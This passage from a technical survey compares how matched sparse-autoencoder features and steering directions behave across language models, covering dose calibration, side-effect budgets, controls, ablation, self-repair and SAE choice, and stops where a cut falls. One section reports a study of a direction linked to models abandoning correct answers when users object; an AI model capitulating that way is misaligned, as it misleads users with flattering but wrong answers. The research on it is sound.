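The simplest approach is to add $\alpha d$ with the same $\alpha$ in both models. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) did this with $\alpha = 1$ for 300 latents in each of four models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to test whether statistics that take little compute could predict how cleanly a latent steers. A step of length 1 is about 3% of the length of the residual vector in Llama and 0.1% in Gemma, going by the lengths Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in the instruction-tuned versions.

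Duan mostly compared latents within a model, where a fixed coefficient does less harm. It still does some harm there because the decoder directions in the Llama dictionary differ in length, and their lengths had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the intervention.

One remedy is to measure the dose in units of the latent's own activity. Danilov and colleagues used

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, d,$$

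where $m$ is the latent's highest activation anywhere in their data. A dose of 1 then adds as much of the feature as the model ever produced naturally. A single highest value depends heavily on the data, and one odd passage can set it. The team behind *SharedSAE* used the median of a latent's 20 highest activations instead, which is less sensitive to outliers. They needed some adjustment of this kind, because the typical lengths of the activation vectors in their four models differed by three orders of magnitude.

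A direction that doesn't come from an SAE has no activation of this kind. Sadeghi and Becker scaled the dose to the length of the vector they were changing:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\|h\|w,$$

where $w$ has length 1. With $a = 0.1$, the intervention moves each vector by a tenth of its own length.

This formula doesn't make steering strengths comparable across models. Sadeghi and Becker used 0.1 as the reference strength for LLaMA and Qwen, but had to use 0.01 for Gemma, where 0.1 gave a side effect about a hundred times larger. They attribute this to the length of Gemma's vectors, which is about 40,000 at the chosen layer, compared with about 10 in LLaMA and 40 in Qwen. Length alone doesn't fully explain the difference, because the formula already adjusts for it.

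The variance figures suggest that it is better to scale a steering step to the natural variation in activations than to the length of the vector. Within one class of texts, such as true answers, activations vary by about 0.01 per dimension in LLaMA and by 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Both models have about 4,000 dimensions, so a vector's typical distance from its class average is about 6 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 5,000 in Gemma. This distance is more than half of the vector's length in LLaMA but only about a tenth in Gemma, so most of a Gemma vector is the same on every text. A step of a tenth of the vector's length is therefore about as large as the typical distance in Gemma, but only about a sixth of it in LLaMA.

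### Reading both models at the same side effect

Instead of matching the inputs, a researcher can match how much the interventions disturb each model on text unrelated to the feature. Sadeghi and Becker define the side effect as

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, $p_0$ is the model's next-token distribution without the intervention, and $p_T$ is the distribution with it. They used 200 sentences from Wikipedia for $N$. $K$ is zero if the intervention changes no prediction on these sentences. Each KL divergence is between two distributions from the same model, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

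The researcher picks a small budget $\kappa$ and compares the models at the doses where $K = \kappa$. Those doses will rarely be among the ones already tested, so some interpolation is necessary. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at a dose of zero, so for small doses $K$ grows with the square of the dose and $\sqrt{K}$ grows in proportion to it. If two neighbouring doses have side effects $K_1 < \kappa < K_2$ and effects $S_1$ and $S_2$, the effect at the budget is

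$$S(\kappa) = S_1 + (S_2 - S_1)\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa} - \sqrt{K_1}}{\sqrt{K_2} - \sqrt{K_1}}.$$

For example, suppose two doses in model A have side effects of 0.0004 and 0.0036, and raise the log-odds of a word by 0.10 and 0.30. In model B, two doses have side effects of 0.0009 and 0.0025, and raise the log-odds by 0.12 and 0.20. At a budget of $\kappa = 0.0016$, $\sqrt{\kappa} = 0.04$ is halfway between the square roots of the side effects in both models (0.02 and 0.06 in A, 0.03 and 0.05 in B). Interpolating gives effects of 0.20 in A and 0.16 in B, so B's feature is 80% as strong as A's at the same side effect. Running both models at the interpolated doses would be a more careful way to confirm this.

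Sadeghi and Becker set a separate budget for each model and concept, namely whatever $K$ the mean difference produced at the reference strength. The budgets came out close enough for a rough comparison between models:

| Model | Length of $h$ | Reference $a$ | $K$, truthfulness | Effect | $K$, sentiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 10 | 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.85 |
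| Qwen3.5-9B | about 40 | 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.60 | 0.0024 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | about 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.56 | 0.0028 | 0.73 |

If effects grow in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, we can convert these figures to a common budget of 0.002. The truthfulness effects become 0.41 in LLaMA, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma, and the sentiment effects become 0.95, 0.54 and 0.62. LLaMA has the weakest truthfulness direction and the strongest sentiment direction. No single conversion factor between any two of these models would equalize both effects, so researchers need to calibrate the dose separately for each match.

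Choosing doses that give equal $K$ doesn't bias the test against a true match. If two features have the same effects on all text, including neutral text, then doses with equal side effects will also have roughly equal effects on the feature's own prompts. If B's feature disturbs unrelated text more than A's does, B gets a smaller dose and shows a smaller effect. That difference between the features is real, but it may not be the one the researcher wanted to measure. It helps to also report the effects in natural units, which show what happens when each feature is fully on.

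$K$ also measures only part of the disturbance, because it covers a single next token after each neutral sentence and not a longer continuation. Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal $K$ need not mean equal disruption on the task itself. To check whether their main result depended on the budget, they recalculated it at budgets from a quarter to four times the original. The best steering direction stayed well away from the best probe for truthfulness at every budget. A comparison of matched features should include a similar check.

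Duan measures side effects differently, by counting the later-layer latents that change by more than 0.05 and dividing by the size of the change in the logits. This shows which other features the intervention disturbs, but it equalises doses between models poorly because the count depends on how each model's dictionary splits concepts into latents.

### What to measure

Models with different vocabularies need an outcome that both can produce, and different tokenizers or output languages can distort each option differently.

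**Promoted tokens.** The least demanding method ranks each model's vocabulary by the average change in logit and compares the tops of the two lists. If the tokenizers differ, the comparison must use decoded strings. This is less of a problem for ordinary English. *SharedSAE* divided English web text into the shortest windows that four tokenizers could all reproduce exactly, and 93% of the windows held a single token in every model. Long numbers and non-Latin scripts caused most of the exceptions. Output language is a bigger problem. One of the paper's latents, for geological strata, promotes "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma-3 but the Chinese equivalents in Qwen3, so the two lists have no strings in common even though the effects are nearly the same.

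Such lists also hide variation between prompts. Duan measured the absolute cosine between a latent's effect on each prompt and its average effect. The groups of latents selected for testing averaged 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With agreement that low, an average list may describe the effect on few individual prompts. Duan did not match the doses, so the larger models might not really be less consistent.

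For the **log-odds** measure, the researcher chooses two sets of words in advance and calculates how far steering shifts probability from one to the other. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker used eight positive and eight negative words as continuations of "Overall, the experience was". They counted only the first token of each word, so if a tokenizer splits "unpleasant" after "un", the measure also includes every other word that starts with that token. Their truthfulness measure avoids this by adding up the log-likelihoods of all the tokens in a complete answer, so it covers the same text however the tokenizer divides it. Neither measure detects a change of language. If a steered model starts praising the restaurant in Chinese, the probability of "great" may not increase.

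The **concept rate** is the share of generated continuations that express the concept. It comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by steering, and tokenizers hardly affect it, except that a fixed number of tokens covers more text in one model than in another. A keyword search would miss the concept in other languages, but a multilingual reader or language model could recognise it. The main disadvantage is that the rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the feature. A fixed threshold for "expresses the concept" also hides gradual changes.

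A language-model judge can score subtler changes, and can rate coherence alongside the concept. *SharedSAE* shuffled the texts and hid the conditions from its judges. Danilov and colleagues gave their judge a more open task. For each feature, it received 72 steered and 36 unsteered texts and had to identify the most coherent change that positive and negative steering caused. They kept a feature only if the judge found the effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more groups, and then inspected the results by hand. The open task can uncover an effect that nobody expected, but it also gives the judge more freedom to find a pattern in noise. Comparing two models this way would also require deciding whether two free-form descriptions mean the same thing.

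Judges may also prefer some languages or styles, which would make raw scores hard to compare between models. Comparing each model's change from its own unsteered score is safer, but this fails if the unsteered score is already near the end of the scale. For example, a text rated 1 out of 5 for coherence can't score any lower after steering.

No measure is clearly best. When models have different tokenizers, the log-likelihood of complete answers seems the most comparable measure for tasks with definite answers, and blind ratings seem the most useful for other tasks.

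### Controls

Two models may respond alike to steering because their features match, or because almost any steering vector would have that effect. The controls have to distinguish between these explanations.

The usual control adds a **random direction** of the same length. A stricter version adjusts the random direction's dose until $K$ also matches, because a random direction of equal length may disturb the model less. Sadeghi and Becker ran the stricter version while steering models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. They separated uncertain errors, which the model seldom repeated when asked again, from confident errors.

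| Change in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors, mean difference | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction at equal $K$ | +7 | +9 | +1 |

Steering along the mean difference clearly has an effect that steering along a random direction doesn't. But a stronger push along the random direction also changed far more of the uncertain answers than the confident ones. This happened in all three models, so the pattern alone would be poor evidence that their "I don't know" directions match. Of the wrong answers for which the model had produced the right answer in another sample, steering along the mean difference corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the apparent effect was noise.

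An unrelated latent's decoder direction is often a harder control to beat than a random direction, because later layers respond to the directions a model uses. The natural way to apply this control to a match is to steer A with its own latent and B with an unrelated one, then calculate the same similarity score. Repeating this with many unrelated latents shows how high the score can get without a match, and the matched pair should score well above that range.

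**The opposite sign.** For a small dose the effect is nearly proportional to the dose, so adding $-d$ should reverse the profile. At larger doses, a researcher can split the profile into a part that reverses and a part that doesn't:

$$E_{\text{odd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(\alpha) - E(-\alpha)\big], \qquad E_{\text{even}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(\alpha) + E(-\alpha)\big].$$

General damage, such as a drift towards repetitive text, tends to appear in the even part. If most of the similarity between A and B is in the even part, they probably share a failure mode more than a feature. Danilov and colleagues steered every latent at both $+2$ and $-2$ times its highest activation. At doses like these, an effect that doesn't reverse with the sign is weaker evidence against a feature, because a latent's activation is never negative and a large negative dose puts the model in a state it never reaches without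 steering.

Duan selected GPT-2 latents by predicted cleanliness and steered with them at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2. The selected latents had more consistent effects at all three strengths. They also had fewer side effects per unit of effect at 0.5 and 1, but this advantage weakened at 2. A comparison of matched features should therefore test several strengths and stop where either model no longer writes coherently.

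### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* comes closest to a full version of this test. It trains a single dictionary of 32,768 latents for four small base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder around the shared latents. For each stretch of text, every encoder scores the latents, and the 128 with the highest combined score reconstruct all four models' activations. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for the others, which trains each encoder to work alone. Each model's latent activations must also reconstruct the other models' vectors.

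The matches are therefore built in, as in a crosscoder, and training encourages the same latents to activate together across models. Training doesn't compare the models' outputs, so if steering had similar effects in each model, that would be evidence that the matched features do the same thing.

The team selected 250 latents that all four models used, that had highly correlated activations across models, and that responded to more than one token. They added 30 token detectors, for a total of 280. Because the sample wasn't random, the results describe some of the best matches in the dictionary, and a typical latent would probably do worse.

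For 90 of the 280 latents, they wrote a label for each model separately, based on the passages that activated the latent most strongly in that model, and only then compared the four labels. All four named the same concept in 88 cases and partially agreed in the other two. The paper lists this among its evidence of functional alignment, but the labels describe what the latents respond to, not what steering them does. The agreement is also weaker evidence about activation than it looks, because the four labels for a latent must often have been based on the same passages. For a typical latent in the dictionary, any two models share about 31 of the 50 positions with the highest activations, and the team had selected these latents partly for their correlation.

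The test of promoted tokens does measure effects. For each of the 280 latents, the team added each model's own decoder direction at four times the latent's typical strong activation, and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most on average. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, or about six tokens if this is a simple share of the list, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The matched latents clearly promote related tokens, which is hard to explain without some common function. But most of each list differs, and it isn't clear how much of that comes from translations and word fragments rather than from the features. The steering was also very strong, close to the level at which generated text became incoherent.

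The team then generated text while steering with 12 labelled latents at four strengths, measured in units of each latent's strong natural activation. Judges rated whether the text expressed the latent's concept and how coherent it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Dose | Increase in concept rate | Coherence when steered | Coherence without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16–0.22 | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
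| 2 | 0.30–0.42 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |
| 4 | about 0.5 | text no longer fluent | 3.8–4.3 |

The coherence figures leave out Gemma, whose texts scored only 1.0 to 1.8 even without steering. The team turned off the repetition penalty at the two higher doses, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Steering with random latents at the same strength changed the concept rate by no more than 0.04 at any dose, which rules out a general effect of steering.

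The dose-response curves of Qwen, Llama and OLMo were nearly identical, and the team concluded that one dose scale works across models. This supports measuring doses in natural units, but the curves are averages over 12 latents. A latent that is strong in Qwen and weak in Llama could cancel out one with the opposite pattern. Such reversals do occur with Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness and sentiment directions.

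Individual latents differed in how many models they steered. At a dose of 2, the latents for geological strata and writing in capital letters steered all four models, while those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition each steered three. Latents for month names, large quantities and the years in citations steered none at any dose. The team relates this to Arad and colleagues' distinction between input and output features, which seems plausible. But the claim that token detectors "never steer" depends on these three examples, and none of the 12 latents was chosen at random.

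The team also calculated Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for more latents in every model and correlated them across models. The correlations averaged 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores, so a latent that influences the output in one model tends to do so in another. This doesn't show that the influence is the same, since one latent could promote medical terms in Qwen and legal terms in Llama and still have a high output score in both.

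The second measurement used 100 latents sampled by how often they fire, so it avoids the selection for high correlation. An automated evaluation gave each latent three scores for how well its label fitted its activations, and one for how well the label predicted the effect of intervening on the latent. Between models, the activation scores correlated at about 0.92, but the intervention score correlated at only 0.37. Some of the difference may be noise, because the intervention scores were generally low. Still, these latents were the least selected in the study, and they show the largest gap between agreement in activation and agreement in effect.

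The paper fairly calls the functional alignment partial. Its best topic latents push all four models towards the same concept, but none of the tests compares complete effect profiles. Steering can't show whether the detectors match in function, because they have no visible effect in any model and so no profiles to compare. They may still have an effect on passages that normally activate them, and removing them there would be more informative than adding them.

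## Ablating the matched feature in both models

Steering shows that a feature can produce an effect, but not that the model relies on the feature when it runs normally. Ablation tests for this reliance by removing the feature on texts where it is active and measuring how much the model's predictions change. It may also reveal functions that steering misses, possibly including those of the token detectors in *SharedSAE*.

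As with native steering, the researcher intervenes on each model's own version of the feature and needs no map between the models. But the damage depends both on the feature and on how well the rest of the model can compensate for its loss, which makes the results harder to compare.

### What to put in the feature's place

An activation always has some value, so removing a feature really means giving it a different value. Let $\mu_i$ be the latent's average activation and $\hat{d}_i$ its decoder direction scaled to length 1. The usual choices are:

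$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:}\quad & h \leftarrow h - f_i d_i \\
\text{mean ablation:}\quad & h \leftarrow h - (f_i - \mu_i)\, d_i \\
\text{projection ablation:}\quad & h \leftarrow h - (\hat{d}_i \cdot h)\, \hat{d}_i
\end{aligned}
$$

Zero and mean ablation change only what the matched latent writes, while projection also removes what other latents write along its direction, so the choice of method can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that all decoder directions have length 1 and that the matched latent has an average activation of 1 in both models. In model A its activation is 5, and another latent with an activation of 4 writes in a direction whose cosine with the matched direction is 0.5, so the stream extends $5 + 4 \times 0.5 = 7$ units along the matched direction. In model B the matched latent has an activation of 6, and nothing else writes along its direction.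 Zero ablation removes 5 units from A and 6 from B, and mean ablation removes 4 and 5. Projection removes 7 from A and 6 from B, which reverses the order.

If a latent is off on most tokens, its average activation over all text is close to zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are nearly the same. They differ much more if the latent is active on most tokens, or if the researcher averages only over the tokens where it is active.

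Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacement values on a common scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false one. If a component's activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, then replacing $a$ with the value $v$ is a dose of

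$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. The dose from zero or mean ablation depends on the data. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, setting it to zero on a true statement is a dose of −2, which puts it twice as far below the midpoint of 4 as a false statement would. On a false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, so it strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

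SAE latents are less prone to this problem. If a latent is off on the second prompt, setting it to zero gives it exactly the value it has on that prompt, which is a dose of −1. Latents that are active on both prompts behave like the neuron.

Researchers also differ in what they subtract the latent from. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus the latent, $\hat{h} - f_i d_i$. This also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the right baseline is the same model running on $\hat{h}$. Otherwise, a worse SAE in model B would make all of B's latents look more necessary.

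### How later layers restore what was removed

A transformer can partly recover from an ablation while it is still processing the same token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model, using factual prompts, such as ones about which sport an athlete plays. The paper compared two measures of how much each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the prediction's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers are recomputed.

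The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, which moves information between token positions, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which process each position separately, normally lowered the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop backups.

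In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda identified late neurons that counteract an earlier attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and do so less when the head is removed. They attributed part of the recovery to normalisation. The model rescales the stream vector to a standard size before computing the logits, so removing one component enlarges the others. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

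Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They studied instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They varied the dose $\lambda$ on these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct answer. Within the natural range of activations, the contribution followed a straight line:

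$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and negative for 52 of them. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight: it works against the core neurons in the intact model, and opposes them less as their signal fades. On this account, the apparent repair after an ablation is existing opposition getting weaker, and no new mechanism switches on. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components checked.

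The straight lines also predicted the effects of intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Proportional counterweights are therefore a convincing explanation for this task, but it is less clear that they explain self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because their weights contained truth-related words, and their only other test was on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of ten heads fitted the pattern.

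*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text, removing them one at a time. Backup heads then contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so that response seems to depend on indirect connections.

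Self-repair can make identical features look different. Suppose a feature directly adds 2 to a logit in both models, and later layers restore a share $s$ of what ablation removes. The measured loss is $2(1 - s)$, which is 1.6 in a model with $s = 0.2$ and 0.6 in one with $s = 0.7$. Reporting the direct effect beside the total effect would show that the difference comes from self-repair. This works best for features near the output. Earlier features act mainly through the layers in between, so their direct effect is a poor measure of their importance.

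Recovery can also depend on which layer is changed. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data. One of them, TabPFN-2.5, typically did not recover from changes to its early layers, even though these left the most later layers to compensate. For some other layers, performance dropped sharply right after the ablation, but final performance was almost unchanged.

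### When one model has a second copy

Self-repair needs later layers to respond. Redundancy can hide a feature's importance even without that, if the model already holds the same information twice. Suppose that a later layer in both models raises the logit for "July" according to the strength $u$ of a "month comes next" signal, up to a limit:

$$\text{increase in logit} = 4 \times \min(u, 1).$$

In model A, one latent supplies one unit of the signal. In model B, two latents each supply one unit, and the first matches A's latent.

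| Intervention | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Add one unit where the signal is absent | +4 | +4 |
| Ablate the matched latent where it is active | −4 | 0 |
| Ablate every latent that supplies the signal | −4 | −4 |

Both models use the matched latent in the same way, and steering gives identical results. Ablating it alone has the maximum effect in A and none in B, because B's second latent still supplies enough of the signal. This difference depends on the limit. If the logit kept rising with $u$, B's two latents would together add 8 to it, and removing one would lower it by 4, as in A.

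A researcher can detect this kind of backup by comparing the loss from a joint ablation with the losses from separate ones:

$$I = L_{12} - L_1 - L_2.$$

In B, $I = 4 - 0 - 0 = 4$. A positive $I$ means that each latent partly compensates when the other is ablated. An $I$ near zero suggests that they contribute independently.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example of partial reliance in GPT-2 small. The model was given sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety scored the model by its lead, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. He trained a small SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such sentences. For each of 16 names, he found at least one latent that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less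 active when it was the wrong one.

He then ablated the ten most selective latents one at a time. On sentences where the latent's own name was the right answer, the lead fell by an average of 0.67 logits from about 3.8. On other sentences it hardly changed. Each latent therefore specifically affects its own name, but on average more than 80% of the lead remains without it. When he ablated the fifteen most selective latents together, the average lead fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model was still correct on 98.4% of sentences.

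Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for this task. That seems likely, but the joint ablation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so for most sentences the ablation probably removed only one or two latents that mattered. Removing several latents for the same name would be a better test. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a loss of 0.67 seldom reverses a lead of nearly 4. Accuracy had already dropped to 98.4% after the first ablation and stayed there.

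The effect of ablation depended heavily on how the prompts were worded. When Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to", the latents stayed strongly active, with activations only about 10% to 20% lower. But the average loss from ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 (the 0.89 comes from a separate run, which is presumably why it differs from 0.67). For the name "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08, and for "Mary" only from 0.92 to 0.74. Two models tested on differently worded prompts could therefore appear to rely on a feature to very different degrees, even though their latents respond to the same names.

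Ablating a single latent sometimes has almost no effect. Miao and colleagues looked for latents that affect calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They ablated 300 candidates one at a time, and the average change in calibration error was about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the best 50 to 300 latents together didn't improve calibration either. However, a probe that read the whole activation vector predicted which answers were correct, and adding its predictions to the answer probabilities improved calibration considerably.

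They take this as evidence that the information is spread over many latents. But their correction changed the probabilities after the model had produced them, so it shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. If ablating a matched pair of latents had no effect in either model, that would be poor evidence for a match, because the same would be true of nearly any pair.

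### How the SAE changes what looks necessary

Ablating a latent also tests the dictionary that defined it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the simplest features they could find, latents associated with a single token. They covered six models and three SAE families: GemmaScope, grouped with an older set for GPT-2; LlamaScope; and a community set called BatchTopK. They zero-ablated each latent where it was active and measured the change in its token's logit.

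The tests covered nearly every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing these latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other latents with similar activations.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant loss | Median loss in logit | Latents whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 0.002 | 71% |
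| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.027 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 0.006 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 0.003 | 96% |

The last column uses the logit lens at the layer of the ablation. A token "kept its rank" if its position among all tokens fell to no worse than about twice its original number. No later layer has run yet, so a high figure means that the rest of the activation vector still points to the token, which is a sign of redundancy rather than self-repair.

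Cho and colleagues emphasise the contrast between LlamaScope, whose latents look redundant on this measure, and the other families. The LlamaScope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other families' results come from Gemma and GPT-2, so either the models or the SAEs could explain the difference, although the abstract describes it as a difference on the same base model. The result also depends on the measure, since Llama's latents are among the least necessary in the table by rank but by far the most necessary by loss in logit.

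Comparisons within one model are better evidence that the SAE matters. In Gemma-3-1B, there was a significant loss in about a third of the layers with GemmaScope and in nearly three quarters with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues also paired latents for the same token from the two families, with 627 pairs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Ablating the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope latent. The difference was typically small, but some pairs differed greatly. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered its logit by 2.72 under BatchTopK and by 0.38 under GemmaScope.

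Sparsity alone can produce differences of this size. A TopK SAE allows a fixed number of latents, $k$, to be active on each token. On layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of the same width with four values of $k$:

| Latents allowed per token | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in logit | 0.152 | 0.094 | 0.060 | 0.036 |

When fewer latents can be active, each one probably carries more information, so removing it does more damage. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activation threshold, showed no such trend and stayed around 0.04. The type of activation function doesn't explain the family differences by itself, and Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe contribute.

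The effect of the SAE also depends on the kind of token. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, ablations disturbed the same number of later layers, to within two, 93% of the time for mathematical and programming terms but only 29% of the time for function words. The choice of SAE is therefore a smaller concern when testing a match between two latents for "mathbf" than between two latents for "the". The differences could well be larger for more abstract features, which are harder to match, but Cho and colleagues didn't test this.

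### Checking a direction before removing it

A researcher can avoid the dictionary by finding a direction from labelled examples and projecting it out. But if the direction is a poor one, removing it tests nothing. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tried to guard against this with an entry criterion. They searched eight instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it keeps the answer.

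In each model, the direction was the average activation before the model gave in minus the average before it held firm, compared within the same question. A direction qualified for ablation only if it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit and scored better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so guessing would give 0.5.

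Only the three largest models passed the criterion. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction in two of them and postponed the third, Qwen2.5-14B, because of a spending limit. As a negative control, they ablated the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had failed. They projected the direction out at every layer so that no later layer could add it back.

| Model | AUROC | Switched to a wrong answer, without ablation | Change with ablation, in points | 95% interval |
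|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (control) | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the wrong switches in Qwen2.5-7B and none in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference is 6 points, give or take 5, by a rough calculation from the published intervals, so it is probably real. The models therefore seem to differ in how much they rely on their directions, even though both directions were found by the same procedure and passed the same test. However, the software used for the ablations made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of its answers, with and without the ablation.

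The negative control is less convincing. Aamir and Bin Adil say that ablating the failed direction has no effect, but the interval for that effect includes −4.8, the full effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. By the same rough calculation, the two Qwen results are statistically indistinguishable. A control in a different model also can't show that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B is specific to the direction ablated there. To show that, they would have had to project out random directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The three results fit their broader conclusion that better-scoring directions have larger effects, but are too few to establish it.

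As a positive control, they also looked for a direction for the presence of an objection, and found one with a perfect AUROC in all eight models. This shows that the procedure can find a direction, but not that an ablation with this software can change behaviour in Llama. Testing that would require ablating a direction already known to affect Llama's behaviour.

### Making the comparison fair

The two models' SAEs should be trained with the same method, the same kind of activation function and a similar number of active latents per token. If the only available SAEs were trained differently, repeating the ablation with a second SAE in one of the models gives a rough idea of how much the choice of SAE affects the result. Projecting out a direction that doesn't come from an SAE is another check.

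The researcher should ablate the feature in the same way in both models, using the same prompts, each in several wordings. Logits or log-probabilities are better outcome measures than accuracy, since accuracy may not change until the correct answer has lost most of its lead over the alternatives. To compare what the features do, the researcher should use only tokens where both latents are active, because otherwise a difference in when they fire will look like a difference in effect.

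The test should start by ablating single latents. The researcher can then ablate related latents too, such as those most often active on the same tokens, and plot the loss against the number removed in each model. Ablating random sets of the same size and similar activity shows how much damage removing any comparable set would do. The rule for choosing the groups has to be the same in both models. If the rule uses effect size, the researcher should choose the groups using one half of the prompts and measure the effect on the other half.

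Evidence that a feature is necessary is most useful alongside evidence that it is sufficient. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't try steering, but they point out that if removing a direction makes a model give in less, adding it should make the model give in more. For a match, this means reporting at least three effects per model: steering with the feature, ablating it alone, and ablating its group. In the "July" example, these are 4, 4 and 4 for model A, and 4, 0 and 4 for model B. Ablating the feature alone would have suggested that B doesn't use it.

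## Carrying a steering direction from one model into another

Native steering and ablation both need a feature from each model. A researcher who has found a feature only in model A can still test it in model B by translating its direction into B's activation space and steering B with the result. If the translated direction has the same effect in B as the original has in A, the two models' later layers respond similarly to corresponding directions.

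The translation is the weak point, because a poor map can make a good match fail the test. Most published tests compare the carried direction's effect with that of B's native direction for the same concept, which shows roughly how much effect the carried direction could have had.

### The two transfer rules

Suppose that one affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) predicts B's activations from A's on the same text, and that a second map predicts A's from B's:

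$$h^B \approx M h^A + b, \qquad h^A \approx N h^B + b'.$$

$N$ is generally not the inverse of $M$, which doesn't exist if the models have different widths.

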